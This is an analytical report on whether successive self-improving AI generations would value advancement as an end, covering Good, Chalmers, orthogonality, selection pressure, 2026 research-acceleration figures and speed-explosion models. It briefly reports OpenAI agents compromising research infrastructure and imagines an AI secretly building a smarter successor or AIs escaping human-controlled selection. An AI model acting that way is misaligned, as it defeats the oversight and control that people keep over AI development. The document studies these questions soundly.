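# Whether successive generations of self-improving AI would come to value advancement for its own sake

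## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems make more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In the simplest case, each AI designs one somewhat better than itself, and this continues for as long as each AI can manage the next step. A generation is one round of this process, consisting of an AI and the period in which it produces the next one. An AI's successor is the AI it builds, whether a modified copy of itself or a new design. A lineage is an AI, its successors, their successors and so on. Advancement is the increase in the intelligence of AIs from one generation to the next.

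The question is whether a long chain of AIs, each building a better successor, would tend to end up with members that value advancement as an end. Such a chain would produce a great deal of intelligence, but that doesn't mean its members would want intelligence. An AI might build a better successor because people told it to, because the successor would help with some other aim, or because it valued greater intelligence as an end, as some people value knowledge whatever its uses.

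People still take part in every round. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how people at the AI company first wrote the code themselves, then used chatbots to produce short snippets, and now use agents that write and edit whole files. Anthropic considers it possible that an AI will fully build its own successor, though this hasn't happened yet, and expects that human efforts to monitor AI systems and shape their behaviour would matter much more if it did.

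### Good's argument

The idea is much older than these systems. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity for automata (self-operating machines). An automaton below that level can make only simpler ones, while one above it can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, Muehlhauser (2012) judges that von Neumann came very close to the modern argument, but dates its first real statement to a 1959 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good.

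The version that later writers quote is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
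4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in intelligence that leaves the human level far behind.

In the third step, "even better" has to mean better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. If people designed that machine, it lies within the range of what people can design. A designer that surpasses all people can go beyond that range, and so can design a machine better than itself. If greater intelligence keeps bringing greater skill at design, the same holds for each successor.

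Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). That forecast was wrong, but the four steps don't depend on a date.

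The argument has a gap that matters more here than the date does. The third step is about what a machine *could* do, while the fourth is about what *would* happen, which also depends on each machine in turn using its ability. If a machine can design a better one but has no reason to, the chain stops there. Good knew that motives mattered. In the 1959 paper he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", and in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he urged people to watch the "motivation" of machines as they would that of politicians. But the four steps themselves include no motive, and a good deal of later argument consists of attempts to supply one.

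### Intelligence as an ability to reach goals

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit a dog, a person or a program equally well. They looked for what ten existing definitions, most of them by psychologists, had in common. All ten describe an individual dealing with an environment. Most imply that the individual can succeed at something, and so has a goal. Their emphasis on learning implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes it in a survey of the main attempts to define intelligence.

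Legg and Hutter's definition requires an agent to have a goal but doesn't specify what the goal is. They allow that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. In their formal treatment, a stream of rewards conveys the goal to the agent, much as a trainer's food does to an animal, so the same measure applies whatever the rewards are for.

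They also wanted an absolute scale, which is necessary for any discussion of advancement. An IQ score compares a person with a population whose average is fixed at 100. If each generation of AIs took a test normed on that generation, the average score would always be 100, even if each generation was much cleverer than the last.

This definition treats intelligence as a means, which makes the question about advancement hard. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then an agent with almost any goal has a use for more of it. An AI's hard work to make its successor smarter is therefore good evidence that it has a goal, but very little evidence of which one. Wanting intelligence for its own sake also seems odd under this definition, since it means wanting the ability to achieve goals without any further goal for that ability to serve.

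Definitions of intelligence that leave out goals don't settle whether a system would value advancement. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) calls the goal-based definition problematic. Pei Wang, quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, defines intelligence as a capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, and mentions no goal. Legg and Hutter themselves record an old definition by the psychologist H. Woodrow, "the capacity to acquire capacity", which makes growth part of intelligence. But a system can have that capacity without caring whether it uses it. The question is about what a system wants, which the goal-based definition at least keeps separate from what it can do.

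### Wanting a thing for itself

Something has terminal value for an agent, or is a final goal, if the agent wants it for its own sake. It has instrumental value if the agent wants it because it helps the agent get something else.

Most people want money for what it buys, but a miser wants it for its own sake. An ordinary saver and a miser can both work long hours and save for years, and the difference shows only when having money no longer means being able to get what it buys. If a currency is about to become worthless, the ordinary saver spends it, while the miser is heartbroken. The example also answers the worry that wanting intelligence for itself is incoherent, because people manage to love money even though it is useful only for exchange.

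The AI case comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which describes an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in all the space it could ever affect. This AI would not value steel, electricity, science or its own intelligence for their own sake, but it would pursue all of them because each would help it make more paperclips.

Suppose an AI that values advancement only as a means to making paperclips has resources for 100 of them, and can use some of those resources to build a successor that makes two paperclips from what used to make one. If building the successor uses resources for 20 paperclips, the rest will yield 160, so the AI should build it. If it uses resources for 60, the rest will yield only 80, so the AI should stop advancing and make its 100 paperclips. An AI that valued advancement as an end would have a reason to build the successor in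 both cases. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Armstrong makes the same point about power and resources, arguing that an AI that gathers them as tools would stop once it found a better way to its goals.

Saying that an AI "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings. Armstrong's informal test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a system ends up making ice cream wherever it begins, ice cream is among its goals. This test is enough for most of what follows, but by itself it does not distinguish means from ends. A system that always ends up smarter might want intelligence itself or something that intelligence reliably brings.

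### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could have "more or less any final goal", almost regardless of how intelligent it is. He describes intelligence and final goals as orthogonal axes, like those on a graph, where a position on one doesn't determine the position on the other. The thesis is a reason to doubt that we can settle this report's question by asking what a very intelligent being would want.

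Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. The thesis could therefore still be true even if there are moral truths that a fully rational being would obey, because a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever else full rationality requires. Bostrom includes "more or less" to allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

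Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. His restricted version excludes goals too complex for an agent to handle and goals that refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. The second exclusion matters here because "let me become more intelligent" is exactly that kind of goal, and "let my successors be more intelligent" is closely related, especially where the successor is a modified copy of the builder. The version Armstrong defends most carefully therefore doesn't cover some of the goals at issue. Such goals are probably still possible, because acting on a wish for more intelligence doesn't tend to reduce the agent's intelligence, as acting on a wish to be less efficient does. Bostrom's wording allows for an AI that values advancement just as it allows for one that values paperclips.

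That an AI could have a given goal does not make it likely to have that goal, though. Bostrom adds in a footnote that his thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Armstrong separates the question of whether an agent with a given goal can exist from whether people could build it, and he makes a weaker claim about the second. His case that such agents can exist is strong. Anyone who denies it for some goal would have to hold that even a highly motivated human society, with a million years and huge resources, would be bound to fail to design an efficient agent with that goal. But he also expects the first AIs to come from particular teams using particular methods, and these teams will aim for only a narrow range of the possible goals.

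The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, from April 2026, gives the two claims separate names. Logical orthogonality, which the essay concedes, is the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist. Empirical orthogonality, which it rejects, is the claim that arbitrary goals would still be the plausible outcome after realistic training, self-modification and competition. The essay draws here on the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that such a process leads to a drive for more intelligence. Defenders of Bostrom miss the dispute if they reply that paperclip maximizers are possible, as do critics who treat evidence about which minds are likely as a refutation of a thesis about which minds could exist.

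### Three readings of the question

"Would the AIs come to value advancement?" can mean at least three things.

On the instrumental reading, each AI in the chain wants a smarter successor because the successor would help it achieve its other goals. On the terminal reading, individual AIs want advancement as an end and would give up some of their other goals to get it. On the population reading, the AIs as a group behave as if they wanted advancement, with each generation more capable than the one before, regardless of what any individual AI wants.

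These readings can apply separately. A lineage of paperclip maximizers that build better paperclip maximizers fits the instrumental reading but not the terminal one. A single AI that values advancement above everything else, but has no computers on which to run a successor, fits the terminal reading even though the population does not advance. Dairy cows fit only the population reading. Their milk yields rise over the generations because farmers breed from the best milkers, not because the cows value higher yields. AI models have so far been similar, since developers want each release to be more capable than the last, and this can happen without the models wanting anything.

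People often offer evidence for one reading in support of another. The Hungarian HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects that evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, will likely undergo selection for increasing cognitive capacity. That forecast is about a population, but it could easily be mistaken for a claim that individual AIs will crave cognitive capacity. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* explicitly argues from one to the other. It starts from a Darwinian advantage for goals that involve pursuing intelligence and concludes that what begins as a means becomes an end. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because an AI that pursues intelligence purely as a means might have the same advantage. People can make a similar mistake when they observe a single AI. If one were caught secretly building a smarter successor, many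 people would say that it wanted to advance, but a paperclip maximizer would do the same in order to make more paperclips.

### Selection in its barest form

The population reading depends on selection, which requires only three conditions, none of which involves genes or bodies. The members of a population must differ (variation), their offspring must resemble them in those differences (inheritance), and the differences must affect how fast members multiply. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, credit the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels with observing that digital systems already meet these conditions.

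Suppose 99 AIs of one kind each leave two successors per generation, one AI of a second kind leaves three, and successors are of the same kind as their builder. The ratio of the second kind to the first grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. The second kind makes up about 57 per cent of the population after 12 generations and about 97 per cent after 20. No AI has changed its goals, and none needs to have cared about the outcome. The shift would not occur without variation, unequal numbers of successors and inheritance. If all the AIs were alike, selection would have no difference to act on. If both kinds left two successors, the second would stay at 1 per cent, and if a successor's kind were random, no lead could build up.

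This arithmetic does not include intelligence. Selection favours whatever multiplies, and Legg and Hutter remark in passing that if the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. The conclusion that selection pushes a population of AIs towards advancement also assumes that the more intelligent lineages multiply faster. Whether they do depends a great deal on who or what is doing the selecting.

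Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people control which systems get to reproduce, from open "ecosystem" settings, in which they do not. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), holds that selection alone does not make AIs selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and who controls them. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that he shares their view of uncontrolled evolution as a serious threat and thinks only that they exaggerate how near it is. They respond by appealing to precaution, arguing that when the possible damage is grave, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against it. That may be a sound reason to act early, but it does not show how near the ecosystem setting is.

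## How one AI would build the next

All three readings of the question assume a chain of AIs that each build a better successor. Good's argument for such a chain left out whether each machine would want to build the next. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument premise by premise, and his version leaves room for the assumption that each machine would want to.

He starts with three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

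1. Unless a defeater gets in the way, somebody will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again on that condition.
4. So if no defeater intervenes at any stage, superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination, or somebody actively preventing the work. Chalmers assumes that anyone who is able to do something, is sufficiently motivated and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. The condition about defeaters therefore covers the gap in Good's argument, since each AI builds a better one provided that it wants to and nothing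 stops it.

Chalmers has two main reasons to expect AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. His remaining premises are about each AI building the next.

### The first step past the human level

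Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because people can't easily improve it to produce geniuses. The step from AI to AI+ depends on the first AI being produced by an extendible method.

Chalmers thinks brain emulation may not be a method that AIs can keep improving to build smarter successors. Past a certain point, making an emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution look more promising, since there is nearly always some way to improve them. He also thinks a dead-end method would probably lead to a better one, because emulated researchers on fast hardware could look for it.

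Machine learning, which produced today's language models, has been very extendible so far. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This isn't direct evidence that machine learning can go beyond the human level, as the premise requires, but anyone who expects the improvements to run out at that level needs a reason.

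### Every step after that

To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI₀, a human or machine, creates the first AI+, AI₁, which is 10 per cent more intelligent than AI₀. If AI₁ is also 10 per cent more capable as a designer, then since AI₀ could design AI₁, AI₁ can design an AI₂ that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. AI₂ can do the same, and if the pattern continues, AI₄₉ would be more than 100 times as intelligent as AI₀.

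If the gains shrink, a lineage could advance in every generation for ever without coming near superintelligence. In Chalmers's example, a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every AI in this endless chain is more intelligent than the one that built it, but none is as much as 22 per cent more intelligent than AI₀.

The percentages require a scale on which one system can be 10 per cent more intelligent than another. Chalmers admits that the argument depends on the scale. If it works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asks only for a measure close enough to our intuitive sense of intelligence for the conclusion to be meaningful.

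The conclusion needs both extendibility and proportionality. If people reached AI by emulating brains and never found another method, proportionality would not help, because an emulated researcher would design about as well as the original, leaving no initial gain for later gains to be proportional to. If the method were extendible but proportionality failed, it would lead to AI+, perhaps followed by a chain that stalls below 22 per cent. Proportionality only has to hold for some class of systems that can keep producing better members of the same class for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

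### Where the chain could break

Chalmers grants that physics and the principles of computation may set an upper limit on intelligence, but thinks it unlikely that evolution has recently happened to bring humans close to it. Hutter, who with Legg defined intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, takes much the same view in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He expects the laws of physics to rule out infinite growth, but today's computers are so far below the physical limits that growth could continue for a long way before it had to stop.

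Alternatively, greater intelligence may be possible but out of human reach, so the chain would never start. Or it could get stuck at a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse even though some very different design would be better. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because a mind can be changed along so many dimensions. A designer, unlike evolution, can also spot a promising design that differs from the current one and go straight to it.

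Diminishing returns worry him more. He replies that small differences in ability among people seem to make large differences in what they design. His example is Turing, who gave us the computer, while the average human has designed nothing of importance. I think this example is weak evidence, since it compares one celebrated result with ordinary ones, while the thesis needs gains that continue generation after generation as the easy improvements run out. Experience in other industries is also evidence against his reply. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research.

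The chain might also continue but produce something of little interest. Chalmers shows that the argument can do without the word "intelligence" if some capacity amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers create still better programmers. Whether the ability to do science or make peace would also improve depends on how closely it correlates with programming ability. He calls this an open question, but suspects that enough abilities will correlate to make the result matter.

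The remaining obstacles are defeaters, such as a war or a technological accident that ends the work, or resources running out, as they do for most feedback loops in nature. The philosopher Prinz, replying to Chalmers, thinks the most serious problem is that human life may end long before any singularity. Chalmers himself thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely, meaning disinclination and active prevention taken together. Either could come from people or from the AIs, which might judge that creating successors is not in their interests. Chalmers reports that cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, in a discussion with him, that the United States government would not block AI+, since it would fear that a foreign power would then build it first.

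Hutter calls disinclination "the most (but not very) likely defeater", then assumes in the rest of his article that no defeater occurs. So two people who take the intelligence explosion seriously both think that if the chain breaks, the most likely reason is that somebody doesn't want it to continue. This means the chain we are using to ask what AIs would come to value already depends on what AIs or people want.

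Chalmers imagines a defender of the argument replying that a single AI+ is enough if it greatly values creating greater AI+. The reply treats valuing advancement as a condition for the chain rather than a product of it. Chalmers accepts that it may work if such an AI is the first AI+, but if the AI comes later, other AI+ systems may be able to control it and block the path. He also expects values to pass down a chain to some extent, so that people who value scientific progress would build systems that value it, and those systems would build others that do. Neither remark establishes that any AI would value advancement to begin with.

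### Rewriting oneself and contributing to research

In Chalmers's notation a single AI makes the next one, and some current experiments look like this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a growing archive of coding agents that modify their own code. The agents don't choose what counts as an improvement. The system keeps them according to their scores on two programming benchmarks, and some parts of the search process stay fixed.

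When AI companies talk about AI building AI, they mostly mean that AIs contribute to research that people run and that produces a new model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which adapts a model to its intended use.) Kirgis and colleagues observe that OpenAI doesn't mention this contribution in its 81-page system card, which describes the models and their risks.

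The term "recursive self-improvement" is commonly used for two different processes. In the first, an AI rewrites itself and might be able to carry its aims over into the next version. In the second, an AI debugs a training run alongside many other agents and the people in charge, and may speed up the arrival of a more capable model without having any say in what that model will value. Only the first gives an individual AI an obvious chance to pass on a desire for advancement, but nearly all the measurements from 2026 concern the second.

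### What AI companies measure

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The most detailed such account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. OpenAI claims there to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher.

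By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI delegates, not that agents could replace three researchers. OpenAI also counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers.

Its figures on finished tasks are more informative. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the agents' output when OpenAI sorted it by type of work, so agents mostly help with work that somebody else has chosen.

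Anthropic's figures, several of which Cunningham and colleagues collect, are larger and harder to interpret. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers estimated that using the model made them roughly four times as productive. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This figure is the most relevant to whether an AI could direct a research programme, though picking the better of two next steps is much easier than deciding what to work on for a year.

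Self-reported gains deserve some suspicion. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the report's case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on an earlier staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. The true effect could still be large, and METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

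### Agents with a research question of their own

Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to what Chalmers's AIs would have to do. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect shifts in the data given to a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further money for computing. The agents could not have looked up the answers because the original findings were not yet public. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

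The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first attempts, but dropped them after small and inconclusive experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of reconsidering the approach. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

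Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and had already answered the question in their own way. The result may not hold for newer models, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test. They also raise a harder problem, that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it is raising well-defined scores, agents that are good at engineering could build many generations of AI without ever having a good idea about what direction the work should take.

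### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to AI research is enough to keep progress accelerating. They distinguish two ideas that Good treated as one. *R&D automatability* means that AI can improve technology by itself at least as well as human researchers can, at equal cost. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computing power used for training). Full automation might not bring acceleration if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

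The paper studies a loop in which better algorithms lead to more capable models, which lead to better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is more than 1. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. They take both to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1.
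- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, on a scale derived from the index.
- The response of research effort to capability is the number nobody knows.

For the product to exceed 1, the unknown number must be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

To estimate how much productivity rises per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the earlier date had not conclusively found that AI made engineers more productive. If the gain is now fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.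 A twofold gain would mean a rise of about 4 per cent per point. An average rise of 15 per cent per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

So the loop appears to be too weak at present, though the people who calculated this call their estimate very rough. They believe the loop is getting stronger, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and an average over the period could hide a recent rise.

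An acceleration could also be narrow or brief. AI might become very good at improving algorithms but much less good at everything else, which is a version of Chalmers's worry about correlation. It might also speed up one component of training until that component reaches its limit. For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50 per cent efficient, it can become at most twice as efficient. Data or compute for experiments could also become the bottleneck.

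None of this means the chain is about to stop. *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes a hypothesis that includes accelerated growth, but the question of what AIs would come to value requires only a long chain, even a slow one. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop below the threshold still produces better algorithms, though progress slows if people and compute stay fixed. So far both have grown, with staff at the leading companies increasing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold. For now, people keep the chain going by adding more staff and chips each year.

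### Who decides which successor runs

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, choose which results to follow up, and decide whether to give a model more compute, hold it back or release it to users. The Decoder summarises three possible futures described by Anthropic: the trend stalls, AI does more and more of the work while people keep control of its direction, or AI fully takes over its own improvement. Anthropic places itself on the second path, where human review of code has already become the bottleneck. People's choices among possible successors are themselves a selection pressure, and currently a very strong one.

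It also means that the disinclination Chalmers and Hutter had in mind can already occur in people. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when the company published its figures on acceleration, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had also just paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July.

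In August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on a model called Astra because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by another 59 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for computers they could no longer use on Astra. Holding back one successor left the total computing power nearly unchanged, so reluctance to build a successor would have to extend to the others as well to break the chain.

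## Successors that are faster but no better

In Good's and Chalmers's arguments, each AI in the chain is more intelligent than its builder. In a simpler chain, each AI would think exactly as well as its builder but run on faster hardware. Such a chain might still change the world very quickly, for example if it did a century of ordinary research in a year. But it isn't obvious that it would be advancing at all.

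### Two years, one year, six months

The argument starts from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at a steady rate, which we can take to be every two years. Human engineers have done the work behind each doubling. Suppose AIs that think as well and as fast as those engineers take over. After two years they have doubled the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. Two years' worth of thinking now takes them one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, the following one takes six months, and so on. In years, the total is:

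2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

Each doubling takes half of the time remaining before the four-year mark, so infinitely many doublings fit before it. This is the purest form of a speed explosion, a rapid rise in how fast AIs compute, regardless of any change in the quality of their thinking.

Hutter quotes this version from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits the underlying idea to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) uses two equations instead of a series. In them, *c* is the size of the computer science community, including machines, with the human community set at 1. *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. *R* is the yearly spending on AI, scaled so that *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting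 price.

- *dc/dt = Rx*. The community grows by the amount spent times what a dollar buys.
- *d*(ln *x*)/*dt = Ac*. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose *A* so that people alone would double *x* every four years.

More machines make computing cheaper, so a given amount of money buys more of them. For any positive *R*, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. This takes about four and a half years for *R* = 1, about 11 years for *R* = 0.1 and a little over 21 years for *R* = 0.01. With a hundredth of the spending, the explosion therefore takes less than five times as long to arrive.

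Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, remarking that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid. He expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the last 11 years. His *c* counts researchers, while Yudkowsky's series is about their speed. The arithmetic is similar because a machine that is twice as fast does as much work as two machines. But extra researchers can't substitute for speed when each step of a job depends on the one before, since a second researcher can't start step two until somebody has finished step one.

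Yudkowsky posted the argument to a mailing list for the Extropians, a group interested in radical technological change, and it soon drew objections. The economist Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that somebody would have to show that it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the AI experiences them. William Kitchen (1996), under the same subject line, thought the first objection failed, because AIs that start at the human level need only speed. He strengthened the second by pointing out that chip designers already use the faster computers they helped to create, for simulation and layout, and that there are far more designers than there used to be, so the two-year pace never came from a fixed team thinking at a fixed speed. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to bring a constant doubling time,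 though perhaps a shorter one.

It is hard to tell how much of the pace comes from the tools. *Sustained Strong Recursion* imagines Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998. The essay rejects the idea that they would fall back to adding transistors at the 1998 rate, so the speed of the tools can't explain all of the pace.

Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, wrote that the series was meant to illustrate positive feedback and did not describe a plausible scenario. He said that nothing justified an endless run of doublings and that the series ignored increases in intelligence. He still thought it useful as a minimum case. He argued that once AIs can affect the speed of progress, nobody should expect progress to keep to a human timetable.

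The series makes the large assumption that all the other work speeds up along with the thinking. To get a doubling in half the time, a lineage has to build and equip factories, get experimental results, and finish any training of the new AI twice as fast, and faster thinking doesn't achieve this by itself.

### A month that nobody can shorten

Suppose only one month of each generation cannot be shortened, perhaps because a chip takes that long to manufacture. The first doubling still takes 24 months, 23 of thinking and one of waiting. The next takes 11.5 months of thinking plus one of waiting, then 5.75 plus one, and so on.

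| Doublings completed | Months elapsed if everything speeds up | Months elapsed with one fixed month per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 36.5 |
| 3 | 42 | 43.25 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 47.95 | 56 |
| 20 | just under 48 | 66 |

The difference is hard to notice in the first few generations. Ten generations take about 56 months instead of just under 48. After that, nearly all of each generation's time is spent waiting, and growth settles at about one doubling a month. The AIs still become about a thousand times faster every ten months, but there is no date by which their speed becomes infinite.

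In the tenth generation, the AIs think 512 times as fast as at the start, so they do their design work in about 33 hours and then wait a month that feels like 43 years. In the twentieth, the design work takes about two minutes and the month feels like 44,000 years. They would surely spend some of that time looking for a way to shorten the month, and they might succeed. But a shorter minimum would only change the final pace. If they cut the month to a day, growth would settle at one doubling a day.

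The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that people who model self-improving AI have neglected generation time, and that it determines which kinds of explosion are possible.

### What infinite growth requires

Many recent models use the equation *dA/dt = kAʳ*, where *A* is a measure of an AI's capability, *dA/dt* is the rate at which it grows, *k* is a constant, and *r* determines how strongly capability feeds back into growth. If *r* is 0, *A* grows in a straight line. If *r* is 1, it grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If *r* is greater than 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity, and *A* passes every finite level before that date. Yudkowsky's series corresponds to *r* = 2, because an AI that is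 twice as fast takes half as long to double.

In this equation, all growth that is faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord uses the counterexample *dA/dt* = *A* log *A* to show that this is a quirk of the formula. Suppose *A* starts at 2 and *k* is 1. If *dA/dt* = *A²*, the doublings take 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 of a unit of time and so on, which add up to 1/2. If *dA/dt* = *A* log *A*, they take about 0.69, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22 and so on. These times also keep getting shorter, but so gradually that their sum has no limit. A thousand doublings take about 7 units of time and a million take about 14, so *A* grows far faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite.

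Equations of this kind treat improvement as continuous, as though an AI became slightly better at every instant and immediately used the gain. Real AIs improve in steps. If every step takes at least some fixed time, then only finitely many steps fit in before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so *A* is finite on that date, however large the steps are. For a singularity, Ord proves, two things have to be true:

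1. The generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite time.
2. The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

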